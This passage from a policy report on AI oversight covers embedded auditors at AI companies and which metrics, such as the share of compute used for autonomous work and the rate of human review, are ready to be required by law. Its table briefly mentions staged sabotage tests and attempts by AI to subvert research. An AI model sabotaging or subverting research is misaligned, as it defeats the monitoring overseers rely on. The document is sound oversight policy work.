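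An embedded auditor works inside a company continuously instead of visiting for a few weeks. An audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and embedded auditors could keep them up to date. Anthropic has committed to hosting embedded outside evaluators, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat.

However, an embedded auditor who relies on the company's staff for daily help may become reluctant to criticize them. The company may also control what the auditor can publish. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's May review entirely, though it didn't use it. In future, METR wants companies to be able to redact only sensitive details, with no power to veto a whole review. One solution would be for embedded auditors to watch for changes while a separate team, chosen and paid by the regulator, draws the quarterly sample.

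### Which indicators are ready for law

The indicators most ready for a legal mandate come from accounts or dated records and need little interpretation. Others need a trial period in which companies must file the figures confidentially but face no consequences for high or low ones. A few are too subjective to reduce to a number and belong in a written report.

| Indicator | When to require it | Main reason |
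|---|---|---|
| Research spending on compute and staff | Now | Companies already keep the accounts |
| Research headcount | Now | Personnel records already exist |
| Compute by broad use | Now, in standard categories | An auditor can compare the total with cluster records |
| AI permission lists | Now | An auditor can compare the rules with the logs |
| Dates when internal models finish training and enter use | Now | The dates are easy to define and check |
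| Share of compute for autonomous work | After a trial | "Autonomous" needs a definition |
| Share of research led by AI | After a trial | The result depends on what counts as a task and as leading it |
| Share of AI's work that people examined | After a trial | A glance and a careful check can both count as review |
| Defect rates and results of staged sabotage | After a trial | Companies may use different standards and easier tests |
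| Pace of AI progress | After a trial | METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely with its assumptions |
| Staff estimates of uplift | Written report | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Written report | Its importance is a matter of judgment |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Written report on each serious case | A simple count makes weak monitoring look good |

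ARI's two main figures, the share of compute for autonomous work and the rate of human review, are in the trial group. Compute is easy to count, but if a person approves a plan and agents then run 200 experiments based on it, companies could disagree about whether the work was autonomous. The trial should not delay the law, because the regulator would receive the figures from the first quarter. Companies would also have to keep complete logs from the start so that auditors could later test different definitions on them.

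A trial could last a year. The regulator would apply two or three definitions to the same logs and have separate teams classify the same sample of tasks. A definition would be ready if the teams nearly always agreed and the result barely changed when a company split its tasks differently. If no definition of human review passed, the regulator could instead require companies to report the hours people spent reviewing and the number of changes AI made, which would still show whether review was keeping up with those changes.
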